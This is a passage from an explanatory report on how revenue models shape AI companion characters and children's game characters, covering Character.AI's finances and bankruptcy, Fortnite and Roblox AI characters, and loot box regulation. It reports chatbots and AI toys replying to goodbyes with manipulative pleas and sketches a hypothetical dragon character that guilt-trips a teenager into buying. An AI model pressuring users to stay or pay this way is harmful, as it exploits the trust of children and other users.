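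### Limits, purchases and cheaper models

In 2026 the company tightened its limits on free use and introduced in-app purchases. Users could also spend an in-app item called "Charms" on passes that removed ads. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes how the company replaced several models that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user told the outlet that the new model felt generic and tended to narrate action without joining in the dialogue. Another called it "way over dramatic". A post on the app's Reddit forum was titled "I’m no longer addicted, I guess".

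Angry forum posters are not a representative sample, and their ages are unknown. Still, 404 Media found the reaction unusually uniform, and the complaints are consistent with the company's account of its spending. Adams writes that Character.AI cut costs by moving to cheaper processors and fine-tuning open-weight models, which other developers release for anyone to use, instead of building its own. Pipsqueak 2 may be one result of this cost-cutting, though 404 Media attributes the app's changes to stricter regulation as well as costs.

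Financial pressure therefore affected the characters, probably by making them less absorbing. The engagement view predicts nearly the opposite. A company that expected every extra minute of use to earn back its cost would not have limited free messages.

The accounts help explain the rationing. At the full price of $9.99, subscription revenue of $2.8 million would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. Free users brought in the $2.5 million from advertising. Even if each subscriber used ten times as much computing as a free user, free users would still account for about $5.7 million of the $7 million monthly computing bill, more than twice the advertising revenue. Character.AI was evidently losing money on its typical free user in 2026. This supports the demand view's claim that long chats are often poor business, a claim that had rested mainly on hypothetical costs.

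Some of the computing bill presumably went on training, which costs the same however much any one person writes, so an extra message cost less than these averages suggest. Limits can also give free users a reason to pay, especially when they reach one in the middle of an absorbing story. But in-app purchases can't yet have brought in much unless the company counts them as subscriptions, because subscriptions and advertising together account for the entire $5.3 million.

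### Bankruptcy and auction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court application lists its high costs first, then potential liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company admitted its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

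Lawsuits still did damage beyond the legal bills. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared off investors, and a company that spends far more than it earns can't operate for long without new investment. This strengthens the demand view's argument that harm to children is expensive for a company.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the winning bid for the app, brand and models at the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash part. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Together the two bids come to about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. A court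 hearing to approve them is due on December 7 and 8.

*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund. Character.AI was losing about $32 million every four months, so the pressure to cut costs or earn more will continue under the new owner. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to the company's safety standards, but the states had already warned the court that a buyer could reverse the restriction on minors.

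### What the dates rule out

Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, more than a year before the app carried advertisements, so advertising can't have shaped the character he talked to. At the time, subscriptions were bringing in well under $1 million a month and investors were paying for most of the operation. If money influenced the character, it most likely did so through the company's pursuit of growth and its wish for training data.

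Users who declared themselves minors had both open-ended chat and in-app advertising for only about five months, from mid-2025 to November 2025. In-app purchases arrived after these users had lost open-ended chat. Minors with adult accounts could have encountered all three, but the company would have been tuning the product for them as adults.

Garcia told the Senate that the company designed its chatbots to keep children like her son "endlessly engaged". She can testify to what she saw of his last months, but she inferred the company's purpose, and her lawsuit was settled in October 2026 without a trial. Kentucky's similar claim is still an allegation. The growth plan and the training disclosure make these claims plausible, but neither shows a decision to make a character clingier, for children or anyone else.

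### Talkie, Replika and Meta

Companies with other revenue models offer a partial comparison. In the prospectus for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong, MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, reported that Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, had about 20 million monthly users and earned roughly $19 million in the first nine months of 2025 from sources that included advertising and subscriptions. That is about 10 cents per user per month, compared with 44 cents at Character.AI in August 2026. Yet in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, 57% of Talkie's replies to a goodbye were manipulative, about twice the share on Character.AI. Advertisers pay different amounts to reach users in different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the more manipulative app earns more per user.

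A prospectus is strong evidence of a company's income, because the company can face penalties for misleading investors, but it is not a record of how the company trains its characters.

Replika relies more on subscriptions, and its best-known product change shows how users' attachment can limit a company's choices. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play, and many users said it was like losing a partner. Reuters reported that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid, typically about $70 a year, for features that included a romantic relationship. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 2023, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the abrupt change had been hurtful.

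The dates and the reversal are public record, but the motive is known only from Kuyda's account. Luka would have made the same decision whether it was concerned about distressed users or about renewals. Either way, a company that sells relationships may find it hard to make its characters less intimate, even when a regulator is worried about children. As far as anyone knows, the users who protested were mostly adults.

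Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising across its apps, not from selling companionship or messages. Since December 16, 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in most countries. A character can therefore be valuable to Meta without showing an advertisement or selling anything, if users tell it what they like. This gives Meta a reason to encourage users to reveal their interests as well as to chat for a long time. Since 2023, Meta's policy has been to target advertisements to teenagers only by age and location, which should weaken the incentive for users it knows are minors.

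In August 2025, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document that gave staff examples of acceptable chatbot behaviour, including "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said that it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The document shows that Meta's written rules allowed such conversations with minors, but it does not give revenue as the reason.

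Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If accurate, this comes closer to showing a motive, since bored users leave, but the testimony is second-hand and concerns chatbots in general. The account by Nie and colleagues is stronger evidence because in it Meta's own researchers name engagement as the goal of training, though they do not link particular replies to advertising income.

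### Records that could settle the question

Many of the records that could show whether revenue targets altered Character.AI's characters probably still exist. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that in November the company offered to sell all its models and their weights, users' chats, advertising and analytics data, and records of consents and age checks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that each chat is linked to a user's profile, and that the company gave risk scores to users it had flagged. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from.

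An investigator would want to combine these with internal papers that no sale schedule is likely to describe in detail:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| A/B test logs by age band | Whether the company released versions that lengthened minors' chats, and what else those versions changed |
| Reward models and their training labels | Whether training favoured replies that users liked, replies that kept them writing, or replies that came before a purchase |
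| Dated versions of the system instructions | Whether directions about goodbyes, affection or questions changed when the company began selling something new |
| Staff targets and release memos | Whether anyone approved a change because of its effect on revenue |
| Revenue and computing costs by age band | Whether minors were worth keeping in the app |
| The March 2026 advertising agreement | Whether payments rose with the number of advertisements shown or the time users spent |

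Any one piece of this evidence could mislead. For example, a version of the chatbot might have lengthened minors' chats because its stories were better. The case that the revenue model shaped the chatbot would be strong if the same version also sent more pleas to stay when users said goodbye, and if staff had written a memo recommending its release to increase advertising income. The case would be weak if the company had rejected such versions, or had released them before it had any revenue target.

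Researchers could also use the saved chats to test the company's role without written evidence of a motive. They could take characters whose descriptions had not changed and compare their replies to goodbyes before and after July 2025, when advertising was new. For chats up to November 2025, they could make this comparison separately for declared minors and adults. A sudden increase in pleading would suggest that the company was responsible, provided it had not switched models in the same weeks.

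Protecting children's privacy could destroy some of this evidence. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and the states want all users to be able to delete their data before any sale. Jones argues that the court should also consider having models destroyed if the company trained them on data it had no right to use, as the FTC required of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022. If a reward model were destroyed, no one could test it to find out what it rewarded. But the company could delete the children's chats and still keep test results totalled by age band, because those totals need not contain any names or messages.

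## Characters that sell in games and toys

Character.AI earned its money from subscriptions and advertisements, and as far as the public record shows, its characters did not do the selling. Characters in games for young children have done so for years. Writers script these characters' lines in advance, so every child hears the same ones. Researchers have studied them in apps that children are known to use, whereas nearly all the evidence on companion apps comes from adults.

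### Scripted characters in young children's apps

*Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) analysed 135 apps. The researchers found 39 by tracking devices in families with a child aged 1 to 5, and took the other 96 from the most downloaded apps in Google Play's category for ages 5 and under. They played each app and recorded any advertising. They found advertising in 129 apps (95%), but they counted any use of a commercial character as advertising, so a Hello Kitty colouring book qualified even if it had no other advertising. About 48% of the apps used commercial characters and 30% offered in-app purchases.

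In some apps, the character promoted the purchases. Barbie, who narrates *Barbie Magical Fashion*, encouraged players to use dresses and shoes that they had to buy first. *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop* offered a free tool and a paid one for each task, and Strawberry Shortcake always said how much better the paid one was. The researchers bought some of the paid tools to check, and found that the metal knife cut through a cake in one swipe, while the free wooden knife needed many strokes. The company had made the free version tedious and had a trusted character recommend the paid one. In PBS's *Advertising in Kids' Apps*, a member of the team describes another app whose character started crying if the user didn't click on a purchase.

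US regulators have long banned "host selling" on children's television, where a programme's own characters advertise to its viewers. Meyer and colleagues want similar rules for apps, because young children form trusting emotional bonds with familiar characters and pay more attention to them.

A later study, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022), measured how many children use apps like these. The researchers followed 160 children aged 3 to 5 who had their own phone or tablet, and identified up to three apps that each child used longest. Two adults then played each of the 133 different apps for 10 to 15 minutes.

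| What the character pressed the player to do | Apps | Children with at least one such app |
|---|---|---|
| Keep playing or come back | 33 of 133 (25%) | 113 of 160 (71%) |
| Buy something | 25 of 133 (19%) | 106 of 160 (66%) |

A minority of apps reached most of the children, probably because they included a few very popular ones. YouTube Kids counted, for example, because characters in its videos promoted their own branded products.

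When a player of *My Talking Tom 2* chose not to start the next level, Tom the cat asked, "Do you want to give up?" *Blockcraft 3D* notified players that people were protesting about their absence. On the shop page of *Kick the Buddy*, the title character told players, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" The narrator of *ABC Animals* offered more animals for "a tiny fee" and told the child to ask their parents.

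Radesky and colleagues also compared 109 free apps with 24 that charged a price upfront. Out of 11 kinds of manipulative feature, the median free app had three and the median paid app had one. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since makers with nothing more to sell in an app have no reason to press a child to buy. Features that prolonged play differed much less, with a median of 1 in free apps and 0.5 in paid ones. Apps from the non-profit PBS KIDS had none of the features except autoplay. In these apps, the revenue model was more closely linked to features that pushed sales than to features that kept children playing, which fits the sales view somewhat better than the engagement view. But free and paid apps also differ in their makers and audiences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of revenue.

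Children whose parents had not graduated from college used apps with more of these features. Neither study recorded how children responded to the characters or whether anyone bought anything. Radesky and colleagues note that choosing the longest-used apps may have made manipulative design look more common than it is.

### What a generative character adds

The character in *Kick the Buddy* plays its line when a player is on the shop page. If a child answers that their mother said no, nothing happens, because the app doesn't process replies. A character that runs on a language model can respond, and it may do so with another argument. It can use what the child has told it, such as the date of a birthday. It can also choose when to make a sales pitch based on the conversation, while a scripted game can only react to events such as a lost fight.

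Mr. Buttons, an example character in Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, is a mysterious cosmic entity that tries to convince players to press a button. Epic, which makes the online game Fortnite, suggests that the game could give the character an extra instruction when a player tries to leave the room without pressing it. The example is a harmless joke and the button costs nothing, but a sales character would also need a goal, a way to notice refusal and something further to say.

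The same flexibility could make a character less pushy than a scripted one. A company can instruct it to drop the subject after one refusal, or never to mention the shop to a child. Being sure that the character will comply is harder, because nobody has read its lines in advance.

### AI characters on the market

By late 2026, children could meet generative characters in two of the largest online games, in a general chatbot app and in toys. These products differ in how closely the character is tied to a payment.

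| Product | Users' ages | Source of revenue | The character's link to purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Under-13s needed a parent's permission | Sales of in-game items | It received descriptions of items the player was wearing |
| Other creators' AI characters in Fortnite | Fortnite is rated Teen; parents can enable AI chat for a child | Item sales, and payouts based on engagement | It can send signals to game code, and game code can open a purchase screen |
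| AI characters in Roblox | All ages for limited chats, 18 and over for extended ones | Sales of virtual currency | Roblox's rules on AI characters do not address selling |
| Ani in xAI's Grok app | The app was rated 12+ at launch | Subscriptions | Its affection score unlocks content |
| AI toys | Often about 3 to 12 | The price of the toy, sometimes a subscription | A parent pays, outside the conversation |

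#### Fortnite

Epic added an AI version of Darth Vader to Fortnite in May 2025, with a voice modelled on that of the late actor James Earl Jones. According to Disney, which owns the character, Epic did not store the conversations, and players could report anything Vader said. TechSpot reports that he was swearing at players within days.

VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* lists the facts the game supplied to the Vader chatbot. Most concerned the match, such as the distance to the storm, but some described cosmetic items, such as the "Back Bling" on a player's back. Epic sells such items, so a character given these descriptions could compliment a purchase or tease a player who has bought nothing. There is no public evidence that Epic used Vader this way, and having him comment on a player's clothes is also an obvious way to make him seem present.

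Since July 30, 2026, outside developers have been able to publish their own AI characters on "islands", the games they build inside Fortnite. Epic Games announced the date in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), along with new statistics that show developers how players engage with the characters. Developers can earn money from engagement payouts and from selling items for V-Bucks, Fortnite's virtual currency (Epic Games, *Tools for In-Island Transactions Now Available to Fortnite Developers*, 2025). They keep the full V-Bucks value of these sales until January 31, 2027, and half of it after that.

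A company that runs a companion chatbot pays for the computing behind each reply and has to earn that money back. In Fortnite, Epic runs the language model while the developer collects the payout, so the developer has less reason to keep conversations short. Epic set no usage limit at launch but warned that it might introduce one.

Epic restricts both how AI characters relate to players and how companies can use them to sell products. The *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid characters that simulate a romantic partner or give mental health guidance, and Epic rejects islands aimed mainly at children under 13. Epic does not allow AI characters on brand islands, so a toy company couldn't use one there the way Barbie was used in her app. According to Epic's *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, parents can turn on a setting that lets their child talk to AI characters.

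An AI character's memory clears after each round, so it loses everything a child told it. The child keeps any permanent items they bought, however, and the game could presumably give the character information about those purchases the next time they meet.

Epic also advises developers on when to sell. In *What to Sell in Your UEFN In-Island Transactions Shop*, it tells them to find three moments "where a player most naturally wants more" and to design their first offers around at least two of them. It also asks for clear descriptions and for purchases that players will be glad they made. The guide does not discuss AI characters, but a character could identify such moments in conversation with each player.

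#### Roblox

Roblox restricts how long children can talk to AI characters and what those characters can remember. Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* requires a "Restricted" label, which closes a game to users under 18, if the game's main purpose is continuous conversation with an AI character without a time limit. A game also needs the label if a character remembers a user from one session to the next, even if each chat lasts only a few minutes. Roblox gives "Your AI friend" as an example of a restricted game. Other games can offer AI characters to children if the characters' replies suit the game's age rating and users see a notice that they are talking to AI. How well these rules work depends partly on Roblox's age checks.

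These limits address attachment that builds up over time, the main concern under the engagement view. A shopkeeper character that chats with a nine-year-old for three minutes, recommends a sword and then keeps no memory of the child would not need the label. Any limit on its sales pitch would have to come from Roblox's other rules.

#### Ani

The clearest example of affection as a score is Ani, an anime-style character that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. Users raised the score by being friendly or flirtatious and lowered it by being rude, and higher levels unlocked more sexual behaviour and more revealing clothes. xAI initially offered Ani to subscribers on a $30-a-month plan. Relationship levels in companion apps such as Replika and Linky work similarly.

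Ani's users had already paid when they started to raise the score, so xAI stood to gain mainly if the next level gave them a reason to renew. This makes the score a retention tool, but it would also generate sales directly if users could pay to raise it. The app's 12+ rating in Apple's store allowed young teenagers to download it, but doesn't show how many used Ani.

#### AI toys

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG published tests of several AI toys. They included Miko 3, a small robot for children aged about 5 to 10, and Grok, a plush rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot. Some of the toys acted dismayed when the testers said they had to leave. The testers were adults, so the results show what a toy may say to a child but not whether the child would stay.

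Revenue is a doubtful explanation for the dismay. When a parent buys a toy once, its maker earns nothing more from a longer conversation and pays for each reply. A subscription changes this because a child attached to the robot may ask a parent to keep paying, and Miko sells one for additional content. But a toymaker could also end up with a clingy toy just by connecting a plush animal to a general language model and telling the model to be a loving friend.

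### A gift for a dragon

Suppose a game has a dragon character with an affection score from 0 to 100, and the dragon gives rides to players who reach 80. Each friendly exchange adds 1 point, up to 5 a day. A crystal, which costs 200 coins of virtual currency, adds 20. A 14-year-old player has 60 points and asks the dragon for a ride.

| What happens | What kind of event it is |
|---|---|
| The dragon replies that it doesn't quite trust her yet, and adds that it has always loved crystals | Conversation |
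| The language model reports to the game's code that the dragon is "hopeful", and the code opens the shop | Game rule, triggered by conversation |
| The screen offers a crystal for 200 coins | Sale |
| She closes the screen, and the dragon replies that it had hoped she was different from the others | Conversation |
| She opens the shop again and pays | Sale |
| The code adds 20 points, unlocks the ride and informs the model of the gift | Game rule |
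| The dragon is overjoyed | Conversation |

The example is hypothetical only in connecting two features that already exist. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* shows developers how to have a character send its "feeling" about a player to the game's code. Epic Games also documents a function that opens the purchase screen and reports to the code whether the player bought the item.

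Together, the dragon, the score and the shop put pressure on a child to buy the crystal, because declining seems like letting down a friend. Each part looks fairly innocent alone. The dragon never mentions a price, the score is an ordinary game mechanic, and the shop describes the crystal accurately.

Buying the crystal also saves the player time. Earning the missing 20 points by chatting takes four days, so the crystal costs 50 coins for each day saved. If the company cuts the daily limit from 5 points to 2, the wait becomes ten days, and the crystal looks like a much better deal even though its price and the dragon's words are the same. Strawberry Shortcake's wooden knife worked the same way. Because of the limit, a company selling crystals also gains little from an extra hour of chat, as long as the player comes back the next day or gets impatient and pays.

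Epic Games' current *Guidelines for In-Island Monetization in Fortnite* forbid sales that give the player nothing in return, such as tips. In this scene, selling a crystal that only pleases the dragon might therefore break the rules, while selling one that unlocks a ride probably would not. Epic's ban on romantic characters would not apply to a dragon that is only a friend.

The dragon's hints are harder to classify. In *In-Island Transactions Restrictions in Fortnite*, Epic tells developers not to pressure minors to buy, and not to prompt them directly to buy or to ask their parents to. Epic accepts "Available now!" but not "Buy Now!" The lines in *Kick the Buddy* and *ABC Animals* would fail that standard. The dragon's remark about loving crystals contains no command and might pass, but its reproach after the refusal looks like pressure.

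Epic also provides a software check that developers must run before showing a direct prompt. It blocks these prompts for under-18s in the European Union (under-17s in France), under-16s in the United Kingdom and under-13s in Canada. Epic lists no age limit for the United States. The check suits messages that developers write in advance. A generative character composes its lines during the conversation, so the developer would have to instruct the model beforehand to avoid such prompts, or rely on Epic's filters on characters' replies.

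An easier safeguard would be to give the model no information about the shop, the score or the player's purchases, and to prevent its "feelings" from opening a payment screen. The dragon could still say that it loved crystals, but it couldn't time the remark to a sale or react to a refusal. An inspector could verify most of this from the game's code and instructions, without deciding whether a sentence was manipulative. This partly answers the objection that rules on selling are hard to apply to conversation.

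### Whether these characters increase spending

No published study appears to have measured how much adults or children spend because of a generative character. The studies of young children's apps counted sales pitches but not purchases. The companion app audits documented what the apps offered for sale, and the experiments on goodbyes measured how many messages users sent and how long they stayed. Radesky and colleagues cite reports of children spending thousands of dollars in apps, and a 2014 settlement in which Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases children made without their parents' consent. Neither the reports nor the settlement shows that a character caused the spending.

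The evidence from preschoolers is also a poor guide to Fortnite's teenagers. According to Meyer and colleagues, children under about 6 to 8 can't distinguish advertising from the programme or game around it. A 14-year-old can recognise a shop, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would recognise a sales pitch in a hint from a character they see as a friend. Generative characters might sell less than scripted ones if players find them annoying, as adults did when companion chatbots acted hurt at a goodbye.

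The most direct test would give every player the same dragon and the same shop, but give the dragon information about the shop for only a random half of them. Researchers could start with adults and compare purchases, refund requests and regret a week later. For minors, studying existing records would be safer than running an experiment. Some islands may have had a shop before AI characters arrived on July 30, 2026, and added a character afterwards. Epic could compare spending by age group on those islands before and after the change, using similar islands without a character to account for other trends. Connecting a purchase to a particular remark would be much harder, because Epic keeps a text log of a conversation only when a player reports the character.

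## What loot box regulation achieved and what carries over

Loot boxes are the nearest precedent for rules on how chatbots sell, because researchers have studied them for years and governments have tried several restrictions. Belgium's ban failed for lack of enforcement, while most companies in China followed a rule requiring them to publish odds, which was cheap to follow and easy to check. Rules on virtual currency and random draws would transfer to character chatbots fairly easily, but they would not address most of what worries critics, because a typical character offers no prize and has no odds to disclose.

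### How a loot box earns money

Suppose a game sells boxes for $2 each, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a rare sword. A player who keeps buying until the sword appears will open 100 boxes on average and pay $200. But about 37% of these players still have no sword after 100 boxes, and 5% have none after spending $596 on 298 boxes. The game shows only the $2 price of a box, while a shop that sold the sword directly would have to show a price of $200, which many players would refuse to pay.

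Many games also give boxes as a reward for playing. *Measuring loot box consumption and negative consequences* notes that players usually earn them so slowly that paying is the only realistic way to get the rarest items. Strawberry Shortcake's wooden knife worked the same way, but without chance. In some games, players can resell a rare item for more than the box cost, which brings the purchase closer to gambling.

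Close and colleagues (2021) pooled survey data on more than 7,000 loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of the revenue. On average, these buyers spent about 19 times as much as the others. Spending rose with the severity of people's gambling problems but had almost no relationship with their earnings. The surveys relied on people's own estimates of their spending and do not show how concentrated spending is among minors.

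Most players never pay. The chief executive of Supercell, a Finnish maker of mobile games, says about 95% of its monthly players play for free, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026).

### The link with problem gambling

Loot boxes attracted regulators' attention partly because people who spend more on them tend to have worse gambling problems. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers. Loot box spending accounted statistically for 5.4% of the variation in the severity of their problem gambling (η² = 0.054), while spending on other in-game items accounted for only 0.4% (η² = 0.004). This difference suggests that the link has something to do with chance and not just with spending money in games.

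People who volunteer for a survey on loot boxes may have strong feelings about them. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore questioned 1,172 gamers who had not signed up for a loot box study and did not know the survey's aims. The result was almost the same, at 5.1% of the variation. Spicer and colleagues (2022) later combined the available studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.27, or roughly 7% of the variation.

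There is less evidence on minors, but it is consistent with the adult findings. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, found that loot box spending accounted for 12% of the variation in problem gambling among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, more than twice the share in the adult surveys. Some of the reasons these teenagers gave for buying loot boxes were similar to common reasons for gambling. Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, surveyed 3,549 people in Great Britain aged 16 to 24 and also found more problem gambling among loot box buyers. Neither study covers the younger children who play many of these games. According to *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, researchers have paid comparatively little attention to adolescents who play gacha games.

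All of these are correlations, and researchers disagree about what causes them. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, people who already gamble too much might be drawn to loot boxes, or a third factor, such as impulsivity, might lead to both.

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from studies that follow people over time. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, followed 83 gamers who did not gamble and 43 who did, all aged 19 to 25, for six months. Those who spent more on loot boxes, or used them in riskier ways, were more likely to start gambling or to spend more on it later, according to the summary in *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*. But the sample is small, and impulsiveness could lead someone to buy loot boxes and later to gamble, without the first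 causing the second.

*No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* reports an experiment in which playing with loot boxes did not make people take more risks afterwards, which gives some support to the view that loot boxes don't cause gambling problems. The researchers think gambling problems are more likely to lead to loot box spending than to result from it. They also caution that theirs was the first direct test of this causal route, and a short laboratory session is weak evidence about the effects of years of play.

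For some regulatory purposes, it matters less whether loot boxes create gambling problems or attract people who already have them, because companies would be harming customers in the first case and profiting from a weakness in the second. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* surveyed 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 people who bought only other game content. Riskier loot box use was associated with more distress, lower wellbeing, impulsivity, and problems with gambling and gaming. The paper concluded that any risks would fall disproportionately on people already at risk. The cause still matters for children who have never gambled, because a ban can prevent future gambling problems only if loot boxes help create them.

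### What companies did when told to change

Leon Xiao, a researcher in video game law, has tested several of these rules by playing the highest-grossing iPhone games in a country and checking whether they comply.

Belgium chose the strictest remedy in 2018, when its gaming regulator declared that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened companies with criminal prosecution. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in 2022 still sold loot boxes for real money. Among games rated suitable for ages 12 and over, the share was about 80%. *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* (Peer Community in Registered Reports) confirms that reviewers approved the method before any of the data existed, so Xiao could not have adjusted it to suit the result. Belgium's justice minister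 accepted the findings.

The ban led Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix to stop selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV/UK's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. But they gave up income that less scrupulous competitors kept, and a parent who had heard about the ban could reasonably have assumed that games were now safe. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that Belgian users were still seeing advertisements for such games when the Flemish Parliament discussed the matter in March 2025. A Belgian case against Apple might have clarified whether an app store is responsible for what it sells, but the parties settled soon after a judge referred it to the EU's highest court.

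China required companies to publish the odds for loot boxes but did not ban them. The UK at first relied on the industry to publish odds voluntarily, mainly through Apple's rules for its store. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie added principles that also called for companies to tell buyers about loot boxes in advance and to keep under-18s from buying them without a parent's consent.

| Remedy | Games examined | Result |
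|---|---|---|
| Belgium: ban under gambling law | 100 highest-grossing iPhone games | 82 still sold loot boxes |
| China: legal duty to disclose odds | 91 games with loot boxes, from the top 100 | 95.6% disclosed odds somewhere; 5.5% showed them automatically on the purchase screen |
| UK: disclosure under Apple's rules, 2021 | 75 games with loot boxes, from the top 100 | 64% disclosed odds somewhere; one game showed them automatically on the purchase screen |
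| UK: trade body's principles, after a year to adapt | Highest-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes | Fewer than a quarter told buyers that they contained loot boxes; fewer than a tenth disclosed odds consistently |

The Chinese figures come from Xiao, Henderson and colleagues' *Gaming the system* (2021), the 2021 UK figures from Xiao, Henderson and Newall's *What are the odds?* (2023), and the last row from a later study by Xiao and Lund.

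China and the UK make the fairest comparison, because companies in both countries had much the same duty to publish odds. Compliance was higher in China, where the duty was a legal one, but Chinese authorities also control which games may go on sale, so the disclosure law may not be the only cause. Belgium's result is less comparable with China's, because removing loot boxes can cost a company most of its income, while publishing odds costs almost nothing.

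Only a small share of games showed the odds on the purchase screen, and a company can satisfy a disclosure rule by putting them several menus away, where few children will look. All four results measure compliance, not spending, so even the 95.6% figure is not evidence that disclosure protected children.

### Two American cases

The Federal Trade Commission has pursued games under general consumer law and children's privacy law. In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $520 million over Fortnite, of which $275 million was a privacy penalty and $245 million was for refunds over billing practices unrelated to chance. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons led players to buy items with a single press, for example while the game was waking from sleep mode or while they were previewing an item. It also alleged that children could buy virtual currency without a parent's consent and that Epic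 locked the accounts of people who disputed charges.

Genshin Impact, a free game popular with teenagers, offers its most powerful heroes only through loot boxes, whose contents depend on chance. Players buy virtual currency with dollars, then exchange it more than once, at awkward rates, before they can open a box. In a case announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that this system hid the real cost, that promotions misled players about their odds of winning, and that some children had spent hundreds or thousands of dollars.

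The publisher, Cognosphere, agreed to pay $20 million and to get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16. It must also disclose odds and exchange rates, and it may sell loot boxes for virtual currency only if players can also buy them directly with money. In a statement reproduced by Gameranx, the company called many of the allegations inaccurate and said the game was for older teenagers and adults. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether selling loot boxes to teenagers is unfair.

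The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may resist extending the case to chatbots. All five commissioners voted to refer it to the Justice Department, but Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from three of its five counts. One of the two he supported concerned children's privacy, according to ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure*.

### Brazil, age ratings and the EU

Brazil went further than the United States. In September 2025 it adopted a child-protection law that forbids loot boxes in games aimed at children and adolescents or likely to be used by them. The law took effect in March 2026, with fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Because the ban covers games that minors are likely to use, a company can't escape it simply by describing its game as one for adults.

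Age ratings inform parents without forbidding the sale. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European ratings system, has rated new games that sell random items at 16 or higher, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). As a result, *EA Sports FC*, a football game that sells random packs of player cards, moved from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16. In North America, ESRB puts a notice about random items on the label but does not raise the age rating because of them.

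The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend it, and companies would have a further 12 months before the rules applied. For games, the proposal contains these main changes:

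| | All players | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | Odds disclosed; players can switch loot boxes off | Banned |
| Virtual currency | Items priced in real money | Off unless a parent approves |
| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Players can switch them off | Banned unless a parent approves |

The stricter rules would apply when a game targets minors or when the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is a minor. Age ratings would count as evidence of whom a game targets. The industry's trade bodies read the draft as treating every game rated below PEGI 18 as a children's game. Petrov points out that, if they are right, a game would be rated PEGI 16 because it sells loot boxes, and that rating would then help make the loot boxes illegal.

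The trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). They argue that it would leave players with fewer games and undermine age ratings and parental controls that already work. Xiao's findings weaken their argument, at least on controls, because most of the UK games examined did not follow the industry's own principles. Supercell's chief executive has a stronger objection to showing prices in euros. Players buy the same currency at different prices, through bundles and special offers, so a single figure could be wrong for many of them. The Commission would use the full price without discounts, which would at least prevent a company from making an item look cheaper than it is.

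### What carries over to chatbots

Rules on virtual currency carry over to companion apps almost unchanged. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited use a virtual currency, which obscures the cost of a character's new outfit just as it obscures the cost of a sword in a game. Requiring every item to show its price in real money would work for both games and companion apps, as would keeping paid currency turned off until a parent approves it. An inspector can check compliance with either rule by looking at a single screen.

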